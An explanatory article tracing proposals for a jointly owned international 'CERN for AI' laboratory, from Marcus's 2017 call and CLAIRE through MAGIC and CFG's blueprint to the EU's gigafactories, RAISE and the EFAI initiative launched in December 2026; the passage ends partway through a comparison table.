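# The "CERN for AI": proposals for a shared international laboratory as an alternative to national AGI projects

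## What CERN is, and the first calls to copy it for AI (2017 to 2023)

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed artificial intelligence laboratory that several countries would fund and run together. The name comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva. Since 2017, researchers and politicians have used the name for plans that share little beyond joint ownership. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four possible missions for such a laboratory: lending computing resources to any large AI project, training the most capable models, building AI for public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and studying how to understand and control the behavior of AI systems.

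All four raise the question of who should own and direct the most powerful AI, if not one state or one company. The question matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A state that built AGI alone, or directed its companies to build it, would control the results alone. The closest existing systems are frontier models, the models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Training and running them takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, which engineers often count in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour).

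Proposals for a shared AI laboratory usually take physics as a model because of cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that CERN, the International Space Station and the experimental fusion reactor ITER all have fixed capital costs that a university, and even some countries, could not afford. But states also had political reasons to accept CERN, and these depend on the terms of its treaty.

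### How CERN works

Ten European states agreed in Geneva in February 1952 to plan an international laboratory, according to CVCE's *The European Organisation for Nuclear Research*. Twelve states, CERN's founders, took part in the 1953 conference that approved the treaty. The Dutch government's treaty record at Overheid.nl lists them as Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia.

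CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) entered into force on 29 September 1954. Seven states had to ratify it first, including Switzerland as the host. Together they had to account for at least 75 percent of the contributions, so a group of small contributors could not have started the laboratory on its own.

A Council of member states governs CERN. Each state sends at most two delegates and has one vote. Most decisions require a simple majority, but approving the budget requires two-thirds of the states voting, and appointing a director-general requires two-thirds of all members. Admitting a new state requires a unanimous vote. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government, and each member state agrees not to try to influence them.

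Members pay according to a scale that the Council sets every three years, based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years with statistics. The Council may cap large shares or reduce those of poor members. Members pay only for the programs they join, but each must join at least one basic program. A state that joins later also pays toward equipment that earlier members have already bought.

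For 2026, CERN lists 25 member states contributing a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay 58 percent of that. Germany contributes 252 million francs, about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each country has one vote in the CERN Council. Associate members, including India, Brazil and Ukraine, add about 43 million francs. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a member or associate member.

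The states that pay the most toward CERN can accept equal votes partly because its research is public and non-military. Article II of the CERN Convention limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and related work, rules out work for military requirements, and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members therefore cannot use the laboratory to gain a secret advantage over one another, and nonmembers can also read the results.

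These terms suit AI poorly because a frontier model is both a research result and a tool that companies and armies can use immediately. A joint laboratory that trained such models under CERN's publication rule would have to release them to everyone, including its members' rivals. If it dropped the rule, its members would have to agree on who may use the models and for what, which CERN's founders never had to do for particle physics.

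The Convention also does not stop members from doing nuclear research at home, and it lets them withhold information whose release they consider contrary to their security. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when it signed, and France tested its first in 1960 as a CERN member. CERN developed alongside these national weapons programs, so a CERN for AI meant to replace national AGI projects would have a goal that CERN never had.

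### Marcus's proposal of 2017

Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, made the first prominent call for a CERN-like laboratory for AI at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva in June 2017. *Reality check*, an account of the talk by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him describing CERN as thousands of researchers from over 20 countries, working on problems "that industry might otherwise neglect." He said that perhaps AI needed a model like that. IP-Watch (2017) also reported the suggestion that month. In July, Marcus set out the full argument in an op-ed in *The New York Times*.

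Marcus's argument started from a technical complaint about deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples until they map inputs to the right outputs. He held that systems built this way picked up patterns in the data but lacked a model of the world that the data described.

Six months later, Marcus (2018) laid out ten such weaknesses in *Deep Learning*. One of his examples came from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who took sixteen models that answered questions about short passages and added a distracting sentence to each passage. For a question about a Super Bowl quarterback, they added a sentence about a fictional player in another game. Average accuracy fell from 75 percent to 36 percent. Marcus wanted harder tests, such as open-ended questions about a character's motives, because no training set could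 cover every possible answer and a system would have to draw on knowledge of the world.

Marcus then argued that university laboratories were too small to build systems that understood what they read, and that company laboratories had the money but chased narrow products. In the 2018 paper he feared that the whole field would dwell on "low-hanging fruit" and neglect riskier work. The op-ed proposed an international mission on CERN's scale to teach machines to read and make the resulting AI a public good. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Stix, 2021), Marcus expected such a body to share results globally, have room for many scientists from different disciplines and fund ambitious foundational research.

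Marcus's premise about companies has failed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859. The news site AIhub noted that week that Alpöge had found the proof with an AI model, and the model was Anthropic's own. Marcus had also argued that deep learning needed to be joined to symbolic methods, which work by explicit rules. A defender could point out that the proof is written in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. That would support some of his view of the technology, but not his prediction about who would make the breakthroughs.

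The argument about ownership does not depend on the prediction that companies would neglect the hard problems. Companies have solved many of them, so the reason for a public laboratory is now that a few firms control the results, rather than that nobody else is doing the work. This reason gets stronger as the systems improve. The practical task has become harder, though, because a laboratory founded today would have to catch up with the companies, whereas one founded in 2017 could have hoped to fill a gap. Marcus himself had changed the mission by 2023, when he favored a CERN for AI safety.

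### CLAIRE's plan of June 2018

The second call came on 18 June 2018, when 600 AI experts from 20 European countries published a letter asking for a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, or CLAIRE. *600 Experts in Artificial Intelligence Sign a Letter Calling for European Action*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), names three initiators: Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of DFKI. Slusallek called CERN "an excellent model" for the plan. Within ninety days the number of supporters had passed 2,100.

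*A European Vision for AI*, the longer proposal by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, described a network of existing and new laboratories. Some would become regional centers of excellence, and a new central hub would serve them all. The three called CLAIRE "the distributed 'CERN for AI'". They thought CERN already worked this way, since physics laboratories across Europe agree on the questions, design the experiments together and share one central facility. CLAIRE would be more dispersed than CERN, because AI had less need of a single machine, and would work more closely with industry.

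According to a short description by CLAIRE, the hub would have a "Google-scale" data and computer center, robotics laboratories and test sites for uses such as autonomous transport. It would employ programmers and technicians but no permanent scientists. Researchers from the member laboratories would come to work together and then return home, so that the hub would not drain talent from the places that had trained them.

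CLAIRE asked the EU, national governments and industry for about ten times the budget of an EU Flagship, over at least ten years. Flagships were ten-year research programs of roughly €1 billion each, so the request came to about €10 billion, or roughly what CERN costs over a similar period.

This design suits academic research better than building frontier models. Visitors can exchange ideas and run experiments on a shared computer. But training a frontier model takes a team that stays together for months under one management, and the proposal did not include such a team.

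CLAIRE also differed from Marcus's plan in who was to benefit. In Geneva, according to ITU, Marcus spoke of "global collaboration" for the common good, though Stix lists both plans among proposals for pan-European laboratories and describes his as an organization backed by most EU member states. CLAIRE was European from the start. Hoos and colleagues warned that Europe was losing researchers to other regions and lagged far behind its competitors in investment, and they cited China's declared goal of AI supremacy by 2030. They wanted Europe to stay competitive, with AI that augmented people instead of replacing them.

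Neither plan aimed to prevent a race to AGI. In Marcus's account there was no race to stop, because the field was stuck. Hoos and colleagues came closest when they called for European scientists to issue an "AI manifesto", like the 1955 statement on nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others. The manifesto would set out principles and guidelines for the limits of responsible use, and anticipate the consequences of creating general, human-level AI. Their plan gave the laboratory no power to enforce these principles on governments or companies.

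### The "lighthouse centre" and the "moonshot"

CLAIRE's idea reached official policy in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 19 February 2020. The paper said that Europe's research centers were fragmented and that none had the scale to compete with the leading institutes. It put investment in AI in 2016 at about €3.2 billion in Europe, against €12.1 billion in North America. It said Europe needed a "lighthouse centre of research, innovation and expertise" to coordinate the other centers and attract talent worldwide.

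The next day, in DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world's largest network for artificial intelligence research* (2020), Slusallek said that a hub inspired by CERN had been a key element of CLAIRE's vision since 2018. AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) lists the conditions in the group's formal reply that June. The center should not permanently move researchers away from where Europe needed them most, its site should be chosen on politically neutral criteria, and it should supply large-scale data and computing infrastructure.

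The Commission instead funded a looser arrangement of several research networks, each with its own topics, and treated them together as the lighthouse. In one call for proposals, the European Commission's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, applicants had to gather the best teams on a topic in a "strongly connected virtual institute". The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* puts the total investment at over €100 million and the number of researchers at over 1,000. That investment is on the order of a tenth of what CERN's members pay in a single year. It paid for cooperation between laboratories, but not for the central computer that CLAIRE's plan was built around.

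In *AI made in Europe*, a statement of 26 June 2023, CLAIRE judged that EU investment in AI had "mostly failed". It blamed the many modest grants and the mistaken belief that coordinating them would produce large effects. This was a change of emphasis for a group that had begun by asking for a network. ChatGPT had since appeared, and CLAIRE now argued that leadership in such systems required unified computing infrastructure on a scale that did not exist anywhere in Europe. CLAIRE claimed the support of nine EU governments. Since renamed CAIRNE, it was still criticizing the Commission in 2026.

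In its 2023 statement, CLAIRE also argued, much as Marcus had, that AI was "too important to leave to industry alone". It cited the human genome as a precedent and said that governments had launched a massive public effort to keep the knowledge open after the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the genome for profit. In fact, the public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and Celera was not founded until 1998. A public AI laboratory in 2023 would have been the latecomer, as Celera was. The genome also doesn't change, so scientists could publish it once, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months and its owner has to keep paying for the next one.

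In November 2023 CLAIRE and euRobotics, an association for European robotics, called for €100 billion of public money over six years for an AI "moonshot", according to AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI "moonshot" proposal* (2023). They described the result as a "CERN for AI" at the center of a wide network. The plan aimed to give Europeans trustworthy alternatives to foreign companies' generative AI by 2030, with the technology under European democratic control. At nearly €17 billion a year, it would have cost more than ten times as much as CERN. It would have given Europe a publicly owned competitor to the American companies, but it did not propose that those companies, or any government outside Europe, join the effort or slow their own.

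## Build AGI together, or only study its safety? The split of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer the UN secretary-general and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, were calling for international bodies to govern AI. The phrase "CERN for AI" came back into use. CLAIRE's list of public mentions, *CERN for AI*, has no entry between December 2020 and June 2023, and then eight for June 2023. One is a letter to the *Financial Times* that dismissed such talk as rhetoric. According to *AI-Relevant Regulation*, an overview of possible models for AI rules, Sunak proposed an international AI body modeled on CERN, and a public petition asked for a similar facility in Europe.

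Some supporters now wanted countries to build AGI together, so that companies would stop racing toward it. Others wanted countries to study safety and leave companies to build AGI. In *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, written that autumn for a course on AI governance, Darryl Wright compared the proposals and complained that it was unclear whether they aimed at safety or at greater capabilities.

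*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described an AI Safety Project for research and a Frontier AI Collaborative to spread access to advanced systems. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) proposed a joint project with a worldwide monopoly on frontier AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, February 2024) added a proposal for a laboratory for public goods.

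| Mission | What goes in | What comes out | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research (AI Safety Project) | Compute, engineers, leading researchers, access to companies' models | Ways to make AI reliable and harder to misuse | Everyone, for safety findings; members, for inventions with commercial value |
| Shared access (Frontier AI Collaborative) | Money from members and aid programs, technology from companies | Advanced AI suited to countries that the market neglects | Members, perhaps only those that accept rules on AI |
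| Public goods ("CERN for AI for Good") | Public money, a shared computing cluster | AI for medicine, clean energy and development | Businesses and agencies in participating countries |
| Joint frontier project (MAGIC) | Member states' support, top researchers, the sole right to train the largest models | Scientific results first, general-purpose AI later | Member states share the benefits; a small vetted staff sees the research |

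Neither Ho and colleagues nor Hausenloy and colleagues estimated what their proposed institutions would cost. Ho and colleagues cited a four-year, $5 billion plan by Anthropic as a sign of what staying at the frontier cost in 2023. CERN's members pay close to that amount over four years.

### The joint safety project

The AI Safety Project took CERN and ITER as its models. Its researchers would test AI systems for dangerous abilities, look for training methods that reduce them, and design safeguards for systems already in use. Ho and colleagues expected the governments most worried about the risks, such as those of the US and UK, to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups. Other countries would join later, so that developers around the world would accept and apply the findings.

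The economic case is that safety research is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so each company or state has a reason to leave the cost to others. Staffing figures fit this account. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, reported in his April 2023 *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* that in 2021 fewer than 100 people at the main AGI laboratories worked on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Alignment researchers made up about 2 percent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 percent at OpenAI.

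The project would not train frontier models, so it would have to study the companies' models. How much access it needed would depend on the research. Outsiders can test a model for dangerous abilities, or attack it to find weaknesses, through an API, which lets them send questions and receive answers without access to the model itself. Mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a network computes its answers, requires the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

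Companies have good reasons to refuse outside researchers access to their models. Ho and colleagues warned that a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these would hurt the company's business and could also give more people a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Ho and colleagues suggested limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing results internally before release. They also thought interpretability researchers could often work on older, less sensitive models. Older models would be enough for developing a method, but finding a flaw that first appears in a new model requires studying that model.

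Ho and colleagues also worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from companies, which need them in-house and where they may do their best work alongside the people who build the models. The main laboratories had fewer than 100 such specialists in 2021, so hiring 30 would have taken about a third of them. Ho and colleagues proposed letting researchers hold posts in both places, and they hoped that the project's prestige would attract people from outside the field. The project's net effect would depend on how many newcomers it trained for each specialist it hired away. They did not claim to know what that effect would be, and they left open whether such a project was the best way to make AI safer.

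Marcus argued for a laboratory focused on safety in his essay of 26 October 2023, *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. He repeated his 2017 argument about the limits of individual laboratories and large companies. He recalled that he had earlier focused on AI for medicine, but he now pointed out that no company could guarantee that a chatbot would stick to facts, and that researchers had just found a way to break chatbots' safeguards automatically. He wanted the laboratory to work on present misuse, such as faked recordings in elections, and on the possible loss of control over future machines.

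Marcus took the companies' poor results as a reason for an outside laboratory, but those results could equally mean that the problem is hard. If so, a public laboratory would face the same difficulty with less access to the models. Its advantage would have to come from a larger budget or from freedom to work on problems that companies don't need to solve for their products.

### Access for countries that cannot build frontier AI

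The Frontier AI Collaborative could buy access to companies' existing AI systems, pay companies to develop new ones or build its own, and then supply these to countries that could not afford to develop them. Ho and colleagues compared it to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poor countries. They argued that commercial AI may handle some languages badly, cost too much, or come with restrictions that stop local developers from adapting it.

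The proposal also gave the Collaborative a political purpose, which it described as more speculative. Members could offer states access in return for accepting rules, such as limits on military AI. A neutral group of countries with strong AI of its own might also make a race between the great powers less dangerous, because falling behind would do a state less harm. But if the Collaborative bought its technology from companies, those companies would still decide what to build and could stop selling.

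Ho and colleagues listed two obstacles. The first is that access to a model does little for a country that lacks reliable internet service, trained people and local firms to use it. The Collaborative would have to pay for much of this, and other forms of aid might do more good for the same money. The second is that the most useful models are also dangerous. A system that can find and repair holes in a hospital's software can find the same holes for an attacker. Ho and colleagues suggested excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admitting only those that had accepted common rules. Under either condition, a government's conduct could shut out citizens who need the technology.

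A laboratory for public goods could avoid part of this problem by building narrower systems. For example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful to medicine but cannot write attack software. Sastry and colleagues also thought that a publicly funded laboratory would have different incentives from a private one, and might push companies to compete on more than they do now. But a government that wanted AGI would still have a reason to pursue it at home, because narrow systems would not be an alternative to it.

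Sastry and colleagues described three ways of sharing a joint laboratory's models. Under the first, the laboratory keeps the weights and gives businesses and customers in participating countries access through an API, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a user. Under the second, it sends the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which can adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it. This gives members more independence, but each license holder is another place the model could be stolen from, and Sastry and colleagues called the secure transfer of weights extremely challenging. Under the third, the laboratory publishes the weights once the risk looks low enough, perhaps after better models have overtaken the old one.

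### Hogarth's Island and MAGIC

Hogarth, who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held shares in Anthropic, wanted the companies to stop racing. He wrote that a few private firms were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth, with no democratic oversight. He compared attempts to build "God-like AI", his term for AGI, to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments regulate strictly and have sometimes halted. He compared narrow AI to new drugs, which go on sale after trials.

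This led Hogarth to a thought experiment he called the Island. Experts would try to build AGI in one highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nothing could leave the Island for commercial use until the experts had proved it safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research, though CERN has never had the power to ban physics research elsewhere.

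Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a similar idea as a treaty organization, MAGIC. Its members would ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed limit was 10^24 operations, the figure Hogarth's essay gave for the largest model of 2022, so the ban would have held other developers at roughly that year's level. Cloud providers, which already record the size of training runs, would have to block larger ones. Member states would check one another's enforcement and restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

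The ban and the closed laboratory depend on each other. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that safer designs would probably be less capable at first, so without a ban a company that skipped the precautions would pull ahead. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that adopted MAGIC, similarly argues that a global cap on compute would let the laboratory take its time. Secrecy protects the ban because, if MAGIC published a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, anyone could apply it to the largest models already in use and make them far more powerful.

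The cap would also weaken even if nothing leaked. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the drop comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result and so allow developers to reach new abilities under a fixed limit. Hausenloy and colleagues planned to lower the limit as this happened. Repeated cuts would bring more ordinary work under the ban, which is hard to reconcile with their promise that most AI development could continue.

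MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. It would move to stronger models only after succeeding, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. The paper concedes that it lacks substantial evidence that such designs would work. One of its precedents is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, under which industry moved to safer substitutes, but MAGIC would impose the ban before anyone knew whether a substitute existed. The paper leaves aside whether the leading states would agree to such a treaty.

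Sastry and colleagues considered a joint frontier project that did not depend on a worldwide ban. Governments from every region could give it more legitimacy than a company has, and it might be cheaper to secure one laboratory than many. States could build trust by raising their investments in turn, each matching the others. The more a state put into the shared laboratory, the less likely it would be to run an equally large secret project. This check is only useful if the other members know roughly how much compute the state has in total. Sastry and colleagues also saw a serious danger, because an oppressive government that gained control of the only frontier laboratory would control the technology everywhere. They knew of no widely accepted plan for governing such a laboratory.

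*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Their proposal is less like a monopoly laboratory than like another institution in Ho and colleagues' paper, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

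### Secrecy and access to models

CERN has to make its results public, but MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by the threat of prison, work in separate groups without access to one another's research, and accept limits on later jobs in AI. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted reviewers to vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. Supporters still used CERN's name. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an appeal for MAGIC that calls CERN a precedent but promises to share breakthroughs only once they are "proven demonstrably safe".

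Hausenloy and colleagues argued that large secret projects can work, since the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project hidden from the public while about 130,000 people worked on it. But the Soviet Union knew about the project, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. Secrecy would be harder for MAGIC, because it would recruit from many countries, some of them rivals, and a thief would only need to take a file.

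The proposal to build AGI jointly separated membership from access. Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but only a small, vetted group would do the most advanced research. Governments would be paying for work they could not inspect, and would have to trust the people who could. A joint safety project would need less secrecy, and Ho and colleagues wanted it to publish its safety findings. But companies could withhold the models it needs.

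Agreements with companies have since solved part of that problem at the national level. In 2023 Hogarth became chair of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested some companies' models before release. The companies took part voluntarily, so they could limit what the testers saw.

Miles Brundage, a co-author of both *International Institutions for Advanced AI* and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, later used many of these ideas to outline a joint frontier project in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*. A small but growing group of companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centers, then pool their safety research, and only then build more capable AI together. The group would keep the weights secret but not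 the project. Outside scientists could study the best models on site or through special APIs, and the public would know who had the power to change a model's behavior. Users around the world would get different levels of access, from limited use of the strongest system to free copies of weaker ones.

Like MAGIC, Brundage's proposal divided secrets among separate teams, but it relied on a large lead over rivals instead of a worldwide ban. He argued that if the leading companies pooled their chips and staff, a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety. That holds only if most of the leaders join, and they would have to do so while outside competitors kept advancing. Brundage did not settle which results the group would give away and which its member companies could sell. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also limited access, proposing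 levels of membership to protect sensitive technology.

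## How the European Union took up the phrase, and what it has built (2024 to 2026)

MAGIC and Hogarth's Island remained proposals. The European Union adopted "CERN for AI" as official language, but the European Commission used the comparison first for a research council and then for data centers. Neither is a laboratory that states own and direct together.

### From a research council to data centers

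In April 2024 the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a distributed institute for AI in science, which would give researchers in many fields the computing power, data and AI tools they lacked. The advisers were more concerned with how scientists use AI than with who builds the most capable models. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki objected that earlier proposals for a CERN for AI had focused too narrowly on science and academia.

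In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen pledged a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", as quoted in CFG's 2024 report. A research council usually gives out grants, whereas CERN runs its own machines, and her pledge did not make clear which model she meant.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". Hoos and Irgens, two of CLAIRE's founders and now chair and deputy chair of its successor CAIRNE, quote the remark with some irritation, because the money she announced in Paris was for data centers. Cyprus News Agency's *Daily News* describes a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing sites. The plan is a partnership with companies, and the Commission called it "akin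 to a CERN for AI". *'Cern for AI' seen as a positive step* (Hogan 2025) reports that some experts welcomed the plan but doubted that it would make Europe a leader.

CERN's members share a research program and its results as well as a machine, whereas companies that rent time in the same gigafactory share only its computers and can each keep the models they train there.

### What Parliament has adopted

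Speakers at a European Parliament hearing in March 2021 had already urged the EU to concentrate its AI funding on one big research infrastructure, according to Science|Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings* (2021). This was testimony, not Parliament's position. In May 2022 Parliament adopted a non-binding report that treated research as one of the main ways to secure the EU's place in AI, according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). Axel Voss, the member responsible for the report, warned that Europeans could sink to "the status of digital colonies".

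The worry became more concrete in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find weaknesses in software. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* (2026) reports that the main political groups called for European models in a debate on 19 May. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, said, "We need to have equivalent firepower". Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, said Europe had "a few months at most" to build its own systems. Several speakers wanted to back companies such as France's Mistral. The debate was not binding.

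The next day the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI and trade, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), which asks the Commission to "incentivise open-source AI solutions" so that Europe relies less on foreign providers. This resolution is also an opinion that the Commission may ignore. Open-source models would reduce Europe's dependence without a new laboratory, but only as long as someone who can afford to train good ones is willing to give them away.

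### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed European plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank that published *Building CERN for AI*. CFG released its first report on 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, and the longer blueprint followed in early 2025. CFG reasoned that large general-purpose models had become too expensive for any single European government or company. It wanted Europe to build its own frontier models and made trustworthy general-purpose AI the proposed laboratory's mission.

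The proposal combines the two missions that had separated in 2023. The laboratory would study how to interpret AI systems and make them reliable, then scale up the approaches that worked. It would also develop applications and hardware. Its safety researchers could study the laboratory's own models instead of depending on companies for access. The two goals could compete for the same chips, particularly if governments judge the laboratory by how close its models come to American ones.

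CFG put the cost at €30 to €35 billion over the first three years. That is €10 to €12 billion a year, or eight or nine times what CERN's members pay. The EU, member countries and selected companies would provide most of the money, and the laboratory could also earn income by licensing technology and renting out compute.

The 2024 design has one hub for the staff, who need to work side by side, and one to five hubs for the computers, which can go wherever there is enough electricity. CLAIRE's 2018 plan, by contrast, had no permanent scientists at its hub. CFG's blueprint added a way of working taken from ARPA, the American defense research agency, whose program directors have money and wide freedom to fund risky projects. Program directors would pay outside teams in universities and companies, while in-house teams would do work that needed close collaboration or secrecy.

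Layered security and tiered membership would protect the laboratory's most sensitive technology. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area states, plus trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A board of member representatives would have ultimate control. Two independent expert boards would advise that board, one on whether the work still served the mission and one on scaling and deployment.

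CFG preferred to set up the lab as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU's governments can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This avoids negotiating a new treaty like CERN's and lets non-EU countries take part. Canada, for example, joined the EU's shared supercomputing body on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). A frontier model is harder to share than a supercomputer, because a partner that leaves could take a copy of the model with it.

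CFG answered the objection that Europe could never match American spending by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built strong models with relatively few resources. The example only partly supports CFG's case, because if a small team can catch up cheaply, Europe may not need €35 billion, and others could catch up with the European laboratory just as cheaply.

### The gigafactories

The Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026, although it had planned to do so early in the year. It now wanted seven gigafactories instead of up to five. According to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), each will have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, making it about four times as powerful as the data centers now running in the EU. The Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion from private investors.

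Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of that €30 billion, or 3 percent, had been committed, and pointed out that the chips would still be American. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, and gigafactories could free European companies from renting American data centers. But they would not protect Europe if the United States restricted chip exports.

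### RAISE

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to what the science advisers had asked for. The Commission started it as a pilot in November 2025, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research program. A year later the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), a group of research centers in 17 countries, won the contest to pilot RAISE's "virtual institute", according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026).

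The pilot has about the same budget as the AI research networks the Commission funded after 2020, which it had also described as a virtual institute. In October 2026, the Commission asked companies and foundations to supplement this budget by contributing models, computing capacity, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first donors. Scientists will get tools they could not otherwise afford, but some will come from the foreign companies the EU wants to depend on less.

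In October 2025, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* announced a separate Commission scheme of EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models. A competition can help a strong team train one model, but it does not provide a permanent staff to build the next.

### EFAI

On 2 December 2026 seven EU states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory of their own. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), lists them as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They and the Commission plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment.

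The funding and computing figures for EFAI come from press reports. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports over €1 billion in total initial funding and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026) adds that the states would supply 100 million GPU-hours a year. The GPU figure warrants some caution because AI agents wrote the article from a story on the news site FrenchWeb, and no person checked it before publication.

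The private pledges come to €160 million a year, about an eighth of CERN's income from its members. The computing time could be worth more, since 100 million GPU-hours a year would cost €200 million at an assumed price of €2 per hour. It is also less certain, because the seven states have yet to settle exactly what each will commit, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

EFAI will be a non-profit that studies new AI architectures, including models of the physical world. Marcus had complained in 2017 that deep learning lacked such a model, so this part of his agenda now has government backing. An advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). IDEAS is also ELAI's Polish partner.

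Telecompaper describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, while Le Fil IA emphasizes open research. These aims conflict, because if EFAI published a better architecture, an American company with more chips could be the first to train a large model on it. Secrecy, however, would make EFAI less attractive to academic researchers.

### CAIRNE's six attributes

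Ten months before EFAI's launch, Hoos and Irgens had complained that the Commission was "playing with words", in a viewpoint that CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) dates to 6 February. They listed six attributes that CAIRNE considers the key to CERN's success, and found nothing resembling the CERN model in the gigafactories or in the Commission's AI-for-science program. The table also applies these attributes to EFAI.

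| Attribute of CERN | Gigafactories | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International treaty | No, companies bid for contracts | No, a Commission program | No, states' commitments still open |
| Independence, with public money only | No, two-thirds of the money sought is private | No, the Commission runs it and companies donate | Non-profit, but with €800 million in private pledges |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each member | No | No | Scientists sit on an advisory committee |
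| Large, stable, long-term funding | About €1 billion of €30 billion committed | A €107 million pilot | Private pledges for five years |
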